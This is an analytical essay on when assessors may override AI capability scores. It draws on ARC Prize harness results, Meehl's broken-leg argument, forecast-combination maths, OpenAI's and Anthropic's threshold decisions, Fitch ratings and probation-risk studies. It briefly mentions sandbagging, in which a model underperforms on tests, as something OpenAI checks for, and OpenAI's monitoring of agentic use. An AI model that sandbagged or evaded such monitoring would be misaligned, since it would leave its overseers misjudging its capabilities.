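| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, and both are correct. ARC Prize explains that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The average of the two scores, 81.3%, measures neither and would hide how much the harness matters, since Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. ARC Prize decided to publish both scores with labels.

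Readers can still separate a score from its label. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, TNW included, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

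If the rubric names a harness, a result from another harness is a separate measurement and should not replace the original score. If no harness is named, the rubric's makers should revise it to name one. The office company might use one common harness to choose between suppliers, then test the chosen system with the settings its staff will use. It should check high scores as carefully as low ones. OpenAI examined the harness because a score was unexpectedly low, and a developer has much less reason to check whether the settings inflated its model's score.

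### Evidence outside the rubric

Sometimes an assessor knows something relevant that the rubric doesn't use. For example, another firm may have used the same system for two months and recorded its mistakes. If most suppliers could provide such records, the company should add them to the rubric and apply the new version to every system. An override makes more sense for a fact so unusual that nobody would have written a rule for it.

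#### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954, and Grove and Meehl returned to it four decades later. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema, and for a certain Professor X on Friday night it gives a probability of 84%. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The argument for ignoring the equation has three premises:

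1. The equation does not contain the fact. Broken legs are so rare among cinema-goers that its makers had no reason to include them.
2. The fact is certain. Anyone can look at the professor and see the cast.
3. The fact settles the outcome. Everyone knows that a hip cast immobilises people, and this knowledge does not depend on a disputed theory or on special training.

The sociologist should therefore expect the professor to stay at home. Grove and Meehl argue that such facts matter even if each kind is rare, because there are many kinds and together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

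The broken-leg exception also applies to AI systems. Suppose a system passes 85 of the office tasks, including all 20 on appointments, and the company then withdraws its access to the calendar. The system can no longer move an appointment, so it would now pass only 65 tasks, which would put it at level 2. The assessor should report level 2 immediately, because the test results do not reflect the change, an administrator can confirm it in a minute, and its consequence is obvious. The assessor should then rerun the test when there is time.

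The near misses from the first office system satisfy none of the three premises. The rule already counts them as failures, raters could disagree about which failures were near misses, and nobody has shown that near misses predict good work in a real office.

A single fact is less likely to justify raising a level than lowering one, because levels usually describe what a system does reliably. But one verified success is enough if the descriptor only requires that a system can do something at all. If the mathematical result that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol is correct, it would establish that the model can solve at least one research problem, but not how often it can do so or how quickly it learns a puzzle game.

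#### Too many broken legs

Grove and Meehl accept the argument about Professor X but think experts see broken legs far too often. They reason that an expert and a formula are right equally often when they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where the expert departs from the formula. If those departures were right more often than wrong, experts would beat formulas overall, but comparative studies have generally found that they do not.

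Grove and Meehl blame selective memory. Experts remember the cases where departing from the formula would have prevented a mistake and forget the ones where it would have caused one. The "broken legs" in their examples are also much less certain than a hip cast. A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner can't be sure that the change is real or that it will keep him out of trouble.

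However, the reply does not show that every kind of departure is bad. Some disagreements arise only because experts weight the same facts poorly or inconsistently, and these can outnumber the real broken legs. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no predictions, the expert departs from the formula 20 times, four of them for real broken legs.

| Correct predictions | 80 agreed cases | 4 real broken legs | 16 other disagreements | Total |
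|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 62 | 0 | 13 | 75 |
| Expert who departs in all 20 | 62 | 4 | 3 | 69 |
| Expert who departs only for broken legs | 62 | 4 | 13 | 79 |

The expert does worse than the formula overall, but an expert who overrode the formula only in the four real cases would do better than either. This is why Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for departures. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether experts could keep to such a threshold.

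The argument is somewhat weaker for AI rubrics. Many of the experts in those studies made their predictions without seeing the formula's, so their disagreements were not all deliberate overrides. Many of the formulas had also been fitted to real outcomes, but the office test's 80% cutoff was not. An untested rubric therefore deserves less deference than a tested formula, but an assessor who wants to override it should still be able to point to a specific, observable fact that the rubric doesn't account for.

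### An expert's general impression

Often an assessor can't point to a specific fact that the score missed. They have read the system's attempts and think it is better than its score. Such an opinion may contain some information, and forecasters have a method for deciding how much weight to give it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger with proposing in 1969 that two forecasts be weighted to minimize the variance of the combined forecast's error.

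Assume that the reading and the expert's estimate are both unbiased, meaning that each is right on average over many systems. Let *s*_r be the typical size of the reading's errors and *s*_e the typical size of the expert's, both as standard deviations. Let *c* be the correlation between the errors, which is high if the expert and the test tend to make the same mistakes. If *w* is the weight on the expert, then

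combined estimate = reading + *w* × (expert's estimate − reading)

and the variance of its error is

(1 − *w*)² *s*_r² + *w*² *s*_e² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *c* *s*_r *s*_e

This is smallest when

*w* = (*s*_r² − *c* *s*_r *s*_e) / (*s*_r² + *s*_e² − 2*c* *s*_r *s*_e)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The weight therefore has the same sign as the numerator, which is positive only if *c* is less than *s*_r/*s*_e. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) also uses the two error sizes and their correlation to derive a condition for when combining two unbiased forecasts helps.

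Suppose the reading is typically off by half a level (*s*_r = 0.5) and the expert by a whole level (*s*_e = 1). If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the weight on the expert's level is (0.25 − 0.10) / (1.25 − 0.20), or about 0.14. If the reading is 2 and the expert favours 3, the best estimate is 2.14. This weighting reduces the typical error only from 0.50 to 0.48.

If the correlation is 0.6, it exceeds *s*_r/*s*_e, which is 0.5. The numerator is then 0.25 − 0.30, and the weight is about −0.08. The expert now shares many of the reading's mistakes and tends to exaggerate them, so an estimate above the reading is weak evidence that the reading is already too high. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, note that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. They show that this is not optimal, but that estimated weights are very unstable when two forecasts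 are closely correlated. An assessor with only a rough idea of *c* should use zero, and with either weight the expert's opinion gives no reason to raise the level.

The company can reduce the correlation by asking for the expert's estimate before revealing the score and showing the expert different evidence. An expert who reads the same 100 attempts as the raters will probably be misled by the same fluent explanations.

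Because levels are ordinal, it is safer to apply the weight to the underlying score. The office system passed 78% of its tasks, and an expert might believe that its true rate is 85%. If the expert's typical error is again twice the reading's and the correlation between the two errors is 0.2, the best estimate is 79%, still below the 80% cutoff. The expert would have to believe that the true rate is 92% to raise the estimate to the cutoff.

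#### Why a full override is a stronger step

A full override sets the weight to 1, which discards the reading and replaces its errors with the expert's. In the first example, this would raise the typical error to 1.0, twice that of the reading alone. An override improves on the reading only if the expert's errors are smaller. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, a full override is the best choice only when the expert makes no errors, and the broken-leg case comes very close to that.

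Levels are whole numbers, so the company has to round, which makes an override somewhat easier to justify. Suppose the test reading is exactly 2, the expert's estimate is exactly 3, and the company reports the level nearest the combined estimate. The combined estimate reaches 2.5 when the expert's estimate gets a weight of at least 0.5. By the formula, this requires the expert's errors to be no larger than the test's, however correlated the two are, which is a much stronger condition than the expert having something useful to add.

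An expert may well meet that standard if the test is poor. If the office test leaves out half of office work, its scores could easily be off by a whole level. If the expert's error is also one level (*s*_r = 1 and *s*_e = 1), the expert's weight is 0.5. But anyone defending the override would need evidence that the expert is better informed about the missing half.

#### If the reading is biased

The formula changes if the reading is too high or too low on average. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists the steps that Bates and Granger recommended, which begin with checking each set of forecasts for bias and removing it before weighting the forecasts.

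Suppose readings are half a level too low on average and nobody has corrected them. The squared bias, 0.25, is added to *s*_r² in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. The expert's best weight rises from 0.14 to 0.31 when the correlation is 0.2, and from slightly negative to 0.22 when it is 0.6. An unbiased expert should therefore get more weight when the test is biased, even if the expert shares many of the test's other errors.

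Removing the bias first is still better. With a correlation of 0.2, the typical error is about 0.61 if the company relies on the expert's opinion to offset the bias, and 0.48 if it adds half a level to every reading before applying the weight. The expert may be biased too, and an assessor who is usually generous needs a correction in the other direction.

Correcting a score for bias requires knowing the size and direction of the bias. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests and leaked answers bias the scores in opposite directions. The net effect may differ between models, in which case adding the same number to every score would not correct it.

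*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, which also limit its use. One is that the penalty grows with the square of the error, so overrating a system by one level is exactly as bad as underrating it by one level. A company that fears underrating more than overrating should address that with precautionary safeguards and keep the reported level as its best estimate.

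The weights are also hard to estimate. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) starts from the well-known finding that estimated optimal weights often perform poorly in practice. To calculate *s*_e and *c*, the office company would need the expert's past estimates and later evidence about the same systems. Without that record, an assessor who thinks the test underrates a system should say which kind of work the system would do better than its score suggests. The company should then add tasks of that kind and test the system on them.

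## Who may override a score, by how much, and what is recorded

Even with a good reason to override a score, an assessor needs permission. An organisation that allows overrides must decide who can propose a different level, who approves it, how far the level may move, what they record and who reviews the decision later. AI developers have worked out in some detail who decides, but they rarely show what the level would have been without the experts' judgement. Fitch, a credit rating agency, and the IMF and World Bank, which jointly assess the debts of poor countries, routinely publish this information for their own assessments.

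### How OpenAI sets a capability level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory tools. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. The first version of the framework also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they did not affect its decisions.

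OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the results, and anything that affects their interpretation, in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached High or Critical, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

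The indicative thresholds resemble the office test's 80% cutoff, but they don't determine the level. OpenAI writes that the decision "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes evidence about how sound the tests were. No level follows from the framework's rules alone, so the group has no reading to override. If it calls a model High after the model fell short on every automated test, it has followed the rules, and there is no override to count. Outsiders could count how often the group's findings differ from the indicative results only if OpenAI published both.

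OpenAI has a decent reason to leave room for overriding scores. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since users may later find better prompts and tools. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, and one of its planned responses is to replace the measured result with a conservative upper bound. Both considerations can only raise a level. OpenAI gives less guidance on overrides that lower one. Its example of a model that has not crossed a threshold stayed below the indicative scores, but OpenAI does not forbid the same finding for a model that exceeded them.

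The advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's safety committee can require reports and review decisions, but only the board itself can reverse them. The board is therefore the only check on a chief executive who disagrees with the advisers, and how well that check works depends largely on how much the committee sees.

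OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it also publishes the scope of testing, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, redacted where it thinks necessary. It does not promise to record dissent or to publish the indicative thresholds, so readers may see a score without knowing what OpenAI had expected it to indicate.

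The descriptors also leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its author objects that High requires a model to automate attacks, because AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything.

### Three decisions about OpenAI's models

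In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the report published with a new model, that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution but did not claim that the model had reached the threshold, so only the safeguards changed.

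OpenAI made the same kind of decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. Again it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, and again only the safeguards changed. Two months earlier, a Bloomberg notice, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), had reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. That assumption treats new models alike, so a High label gives little information about any one of them.

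A precaution can later look like a finding. In September 2026, OpenAI still described the February model as one it had "treated as" High. But a month earlier, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. The two announcements don't show whether OpenAI had gathered firm evidence about the newer model or had carried the precaution forward and changed the wording.

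#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The third decision took two steps. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not classified the model as Critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

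OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring of advanced models used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These precautions were demanding, but OpenAI could take them without first proving what the model could do.

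On 1 September OpenAI changed the reported level. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown security flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

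The evidence included test scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for flaws that are already public. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

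The rest came from experts, who directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

The expert tests are much closer to the first condition than the perfect ExploitBench score is, because the condition concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. But the condition also requires success in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes two, a modern browser and an operating system. It may have tested more, and success against these two suggests that other software would be vulnerable as well, but someone still had to decide that this was enough. No fixed rule turned the results into a level, so the September decision was a judgement within the rules rather than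 an override.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rules for what happens next. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical, and committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the 2025 wording of the Critical threshold to Astra and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work.

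OpenAI would defend itself by saying that it specified the safeguards as it went along. At the Critical level, it requires them to stop malicious users and to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. A critic could reply that a company writing the standard while preparing a release is likely to write one it can meet. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with separate risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anyone recording a decision like this one should therefore name the document and version that the deciders applied.

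### Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two levels for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

To assess Opus 5.5 for CB-2, Anthropic first ran a set of evaluations. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, the more lightly restricted version of a model that Anthropic had released three weeks before. Anthropic had already decided that certain weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. It judged that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic explains the result by the weaknesses and their importance and doesn't mention a cutoff score, so there was no fixed rule for interpreting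 the scores.

This is a reasonable way to use evidence. If a model fails at something essential to making a new weapon, high scores on everything else do not make it more dangerous, which is the case for an "every aspect" rule. But readers have to trust Anthropic that the remaining weaknesses are in essential skills and that a skilled user could not work around them. The word "several" also implies that the model may have improved in other aspects. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to check by listing the disqualifying weaknesses before testing a model, then marking each one as present or absent.

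Judging each model by comparison with the last one can also hide gradual gains. If every release is a fifth of a level better than its predecessor, each comparison shows only a modest difference, but after five releases the models have gained a whole level. The company can avoid this by comparing some models directly with the original descriptor, or by keeping one old model as a permanent reference.

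CB-1 is harder to classify, because "treat as having" could express a finding or a precaution, and Anthropic's explanation again gives no fixed reading. The safeguards did not change either, since Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological protections as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For cyber misuse, Anthropic changed only the safeguards and described the change that way. It chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and expects to narrow the margin once its filters block fewer harmless requests.

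For AI research, Anthropic comes closer to a numerical rule. It looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and its internal measures don't show one. Experts still have to judge how much of any speed-up comes from AI and how much from extra staff or computing power.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and a company called Frontier Design also evaluated the model before release, and that the system card describes the external findings on AI research as consistent with Anthropic's own. External tests are a useful check on scores but a weaker check on a decision about which weaknesses matter, unless the testers know how Anthropic reached that decision and are free to publish their disagreement.

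Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and new weapons (*Risk Report*, August 2026). If Anthropic doesn't reassess older models under the new thresholds, a reader who compares levels from before and after August may mistake a new definition for a change in ability.

Anthropic's record of small corrections is better. In the changelog of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) noted on 25 June that the card's summary had called alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) "low" while the detailed section called it "very low". It changed the summary to match. The same entry withdraws the description of a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. In both cases readers can see the old text, the new text, the date and the reason, and they would need little more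 for an override.

### Fitch's sovereign ratings

Fitch rates how likely governments are to repay their debts. Its scale runs from AAA down to default in steps called notches. For example, BBB+ is one notch above BBB. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Fitch starts from the result of a formula.

The formula is a regression model, fitted to past ratings and economic data, with 18 variables such as government debt, inflation and the quality of governance. Most are three-year averages that include one forecast year. The model returns a score that corresponds to a rating. A committee then applies what Fitch calls the qualitative overlay, to account for factors the model leaves out or captures badly. Even before this step, the score depends on judgement, because analysts supply the forecasts.

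Under Fitch's sovereign rating criteria, the committee can adjust the model's rating in four areas: the country's structure and institutions, its economic performance and policies, its public finances, and its external finances. It may add or subtract up to two notches in each, and normally no more than three overall. Suppose the model rates a country BBB, and the committee wants to add two notches for strong institutions and two for large foreign reserves. The cap allows only three of the four, so the rating is A instead of A+. The overall cap also keeps analysts from splitting one argument between two areas to get extra notches.

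When a government is close to default, with a rating of CCC+ or below, Fitch's committees rely on written definitions of each rating and don't use the model or the overlay to explain the result. This makes sense because a war or a missed payment can matter more than all 18 of the model's variables, and the overlay's three notches might not be enough.

When Fitch publishes a rating that used the model, it states the model's result, the notches added or removed in each area, and a reason for each, so readers can trace how the model's result led to the final rating. Analysts prepare the case for a committee, which makes the decision. European Union rules also require rating agencies to review government ratings at least every six months, so an overlay cannot stand indefinitely without being re-examined.

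The published reasons also show when the model needs to be fixed. After the 2020 recession, the model's results fell for many countries because their growth had become so volatile. Fitch's committees repeatedly added a notch to offset this, on the ground that the pandemic was an exceptional shock and the country could absorb it without lasting damage. Although each override looks justified on its own, together they show that the formula handled a global event badly, which is a reason to change it. Fitch might answer that deciding case by case let its committees withhold the notch where they expected lasting damage. Either way, outsiders could see the pattern only because Fitch had published the model's result next to the final rating.

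### Debt ratings for low-income countries

The IMF and the World Bank use a joint framework to judge whether a low-income country is likely to have trouble paying its debts. The version described here took effect in 2018. The two institutions have since been reviewing it, so its figures may change.

Staff first classify a country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong, using a formula that includes the quality of its policies, its growth and its foreign reserves. This class determines the thresholds for foreign debt. The "present value" of debt is what its future repayments are worth today, which is lower for loans with low interest rates.

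| Measure of foreign debt | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value, % of GDP | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Present value, % of exports | 140 | 180 | 240 |
| Yearly repayments and interest, % of exports | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Yearly repayments and interest, % of government revenue | 14 | 18 | 23 |

The staff then project the four measures under a baseline forecast and under stress tests, such as a fall in exports. The mechanical signal is low risk if the debt stays below every threshold throughout, moderate if it crosses one only in a stress test, and high if it crosses one in the baseline. Suppose a country with medium capacity stays below the other three thresholds, and the present value of its debt peaks at 38% of GDP in the baseline and 44% in a stress test. Its signal is moderate, but would be high if the baseline peaked at 41%. A country that is already failing to pay gets a fourth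 rating, "in debt distress".

Staff may then depart from the signal if they know of something important that the model omits. The framework has no numerical cap like Fitch's, but there are so few ratings that no country can move very far. The staff of both institutions prepare the analysis, which goes to their executive boards. The published version includes the final rating, whether staff applied judgement, and their reasons for doing so. The rating affects whether the World Bank offers a country grants or loans.

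For example, in the analysis published with the IMF's 2018 review of Bhutan's economy, the country's debt was well above the thresholds in the baseline, which signals high risk, but staff gave a final rating of moderate. Most of the debt had paid for hydropower plants under an agreement with India, which lent the money, bore the financial and construction risks, and bought the surplus electricity at a price that covered the costs plus a return.

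The case for this override is strong. The thresholds treat debt for a power plant with a guaranteed buyer like any other debt, and anyone can check the agreement between the two governments. The effect on repayment is less certain than the effect of a broken leg on a trip to the cinema, since a plant can open years late and a buyer can renegotiate. But the published analysis includes both the breach and the argument for the override, so a reader who trusts the agreement less can restore the "high" rating and know which assumption they have rejected.

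### What an adequate record contains

Fitch and the two lenders publish the original result, the final result and the reason for the difference. An adequate record needs all three, and the AI cases show what else it should include.

- **Original reading.** The record gives the reading with the raw score and the version of the rubric. If the rules produce no reading, as in OpenAI's framework, the record should give the indicative result.
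- **Reported level.** This is the level after the override. Any safeguards get a separate line.
- **Ground.** The deciders name the fact that the rubric missed and explain why it calls for an override and not a correction or a new test.
- **Evidence.** They describe what they checked, and mark which parts came from scores and which from judgement.
- **Decider and interests.** The record names whoever proposed the change and whoever approved it, with anything they stand to gain.
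- **Dissent.** It gives the best argument against the change, and the deciders' answer.
- **Review.** It sets a date, and what happens if nobody has carried out the review by then.

It can be hard to tell which score serves a company's interests. The Critical label created weeks of work for OpenAI and brought tighter restrictions on Astra's use, which makes the finding more believable. The label also advertised Astra as the most capable hacking tool OpenAI had made. Outsiders can't weigh these motives precisely, but they can at least ask whether the people who approved the level were also responsible for the release date.

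OpenAI's announcement about Astra would fill part of this record, since it gives the reported level, the conditions and a fair amount of evidence. It does not name the people who decided, mention any dissent, set a date for reconsidering the level or connect the scores with indicative thresholds. OpenAI has good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of an unpatched browser flaw would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the names of the people who decided or the review date.

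Here is a complete record for an invented case that uses the office test. The system passed comfortably, but its supplier then withdrew a function.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and rules | Office assistant, version 4; office rubric, version 2; tested 14 September |
| Original reading | 86 of 100, level 3 |
| Reported level | Level 2, from 2 October |
| Ground | On 1 October the supplier stopped the system from opening attachments. The rubric has no rule for functions that disappear after a test. |
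| Evidence | The supplier's notice. An administrator sent the system three files, and it opened none. From the task files: 14 of the 86 passes needed an attachment, which leaves 72. |
| Proposed by | The assessor who ran the September test |
| Decided by | The head of testing, who has no role in buying the system. Her department will have to pay for a new test. |
| Dissent | The finance manager, who chose the system, expects it to pass at least 8 of the 14 tasks if staff paste in the text of each attachment. That would bring it back to 80. |
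| Answer to dissent | Level 3 means "without help", and pasting in the text is help. |
| Safeguards | A person continues to approve every payment, as for level 3. |
| Review | Rerun the 14 tasks by 16 October. If nobody has, the system has no valid level from that date. |

The dissent is the most useful entry here because it narrows a disagreement about the system to one about the word "help", which the company can settle in the next version of the rubric. The line on safeguards keeps the requirement to approve payments. Under the company's rules, a lower level would otherwise have removed that requirement just when the system had become less reliable.

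The review line ends the override without restoring the old score, so the system has no valid level and somebody has to act. If the override simply expired, the system would return to level 3 without a new test. If it never expired, the company might keep reporting level 2 long after the supplier had restored the function.

The company should file the same record when the head of testing rejects a proposed override. Otherwise it will know how approved overrides worked out but not whether it was right to reject the others, and it won't be able to tell whether its assessors or its head of testing has good judgement.

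### Whether to cap the movement

A cap on the size of overrides limits the damage from a bad one, but it can also prevent a good one from fully correcting a wrong score. Which effect is larger depends on how often large overrides are right. Suppose assessors using a five-level scale propose 70 overrides. Sixty would move a score by one level, and 40 of these are right. The other ten would move a score by three levels, and two of these are right. In the remaining 28 cases, the original score was correct. The table shows the total error in the reported scores, in levels, treating every level as the same size.

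| Policy | Error from the 60 small moves | Error from the 10 large moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Overrides of at most one level | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| No cap | 20 | 24 | 44 |

Here the cap does best because it allows small moves, which the assessors are fairly good at, and limits large ones, which they are bad at. The result reverses if assessors propose large moves only when they have a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the rubric doesn't take into account. If all ten large moves were right, the cap would leave 20 levels of error that an uncapped policy would remove. The assessors' track record would show which case is closer to the truth, but few AI developers could produce one.

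A total also gives every level of error the same weight. Under the cap, two systems in the example remain two levels away from their true level. If both are more dangerous than their reported level, those four levels of error may do far more harm than the rest. If each of those four levels counts for more than four ordinary levels of error, having no cap is better than having this one.

Caps also work differently on short scales. Fitch's limit of three notches is small on a scale of about 20 steps. OpenAI has only two thresholds, so a cap of one level would rule out only a jump from below High straight to Critical. That is the jump OpenAI would most need to make quickly if a new model turned out to be far more capable than its tests suggested.

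An organisation can keep most of a cap's benefit and avoid its worst drawback by capping only changes to the reported level. On the office scale, one assessor with a second person's approval might move a level by one. If the evidence points to a larger error, the company should withdraw the reading and test again, rather than keep publishing it or let the assessor pick a distant level. Fitch does much the same when it stops using its model near default.

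The rules need not limit how far safeguards can be raised, because raising them does not require anyone to claim that the system has reached a particular capability level. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to call the model Critical. The conditions for lowering safeguards should be stricter. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

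## Whether expert overrides have improved accuracy in other fields

Few AI developers could show how often their overrides turned out to be right. Probation services, employers and manufacturers can check theirs more easily, because they eventually learn who committed another crime, which employees stayed and how much they sold.

Researchers in these fields have made three kinds of comparison, which people who cite them often mix up. Some studies compare an expert's prediction with a formula's, usually without showing the expert the formula's result. Others show the expert that result, allow changes, and check whether the changed prediction is more accurate than the original. A third group asks experts to rate a fixed list of factors, then compares their overall verdict with the sum of their ratings. Only the second kind tests overrides directly, because it keeps both the original and the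 changed result. The other two measure how good expert judgement is, but not whether experts know when to override a score.

### Experts against formulas

Meehl collected the early evidence in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It covered about 20 studies, and Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method did as well as the experts or better in all of them. One was Sarbin's 1943 study of 162 new university students. Counsellors predicted each student's grades from an interview, test scores and other records. An equation predicted the same grades from only the student's rank at school and the result of one aptitude test. The equation did somewhat better for men and about equally well for women, although the counsellors had both of its inputs and much more information.

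*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives a lower figure for the experts, at most 5%. By any of these counts, experts rarely beat formulas, but it is an exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts, because a large share of the studies were close to a draw.

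By one count, the experts clearly did better in eight studies. Grove and Meehl found no subject or type of expert these studies had in common. They attributed the results to chance and to the extra information the experts had usually received. An override is supposed to contribute extra information, so these exceptions offer some support for overrides. But the 2000 review found that experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview, which suggests that impressions of a person are a poor kind of extra information.

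More recent findings are consistent with the older results. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) covers 31 studies and 45,673 judgements about whether people would reoffend. Total scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgement did.

Unlike Sarbin's counsellors, an expert who overrides a score starts from the formula's answer. In a textbook discussion of prediction, Petersen concludes that formulas are usually more accurate than experts, even when the experts have seen the formulas' results. Much of the direct evidence for this comes from probation.

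### Overrides of offender risk scores

Probation officers often score each person they supervise on a standard assessment and convert the total into a risk level. Many of these tools let the officer override that level. The file contains both the original level and the officer's, so researchers can check a few years later which one better predicted new offences.

They usually measure this with the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

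Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied the LS/CMI, a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, in Canada. Among people convicted of sex crimes, its AUC was 0.77 for new offences of any kind and 0.74 for both violent and sexual ones. Officers raised risk levels far more often than they lowered them, and their changes made the predictions less accurate, especially for sex offenders, whose risk they raised too far. Characteristics unrelated to the risk of reoffending also influenced the changes.

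In the largest single study, *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. They also reviewed earlier work, including studies by McCafferty (2015), Schmidt and colleagues (2016), and Guay and Parent (2018).

| Study | People assessed | Levels changed | Direction | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
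| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 adults in Canada | 35% of sex offenders, 15% of others | Mostly up | Worse |
| McCafferty | 11,008 young people in Ohio | 7% | Not stated | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 young people in Canada | 74% of sex offenders, 42% of others | All up | Worse |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 adults in Canada | 6.5% | 144 down, 93 up | Worse for the changed cases |
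| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 adults in the United States | 10.6% | Nearly all up | Worse |

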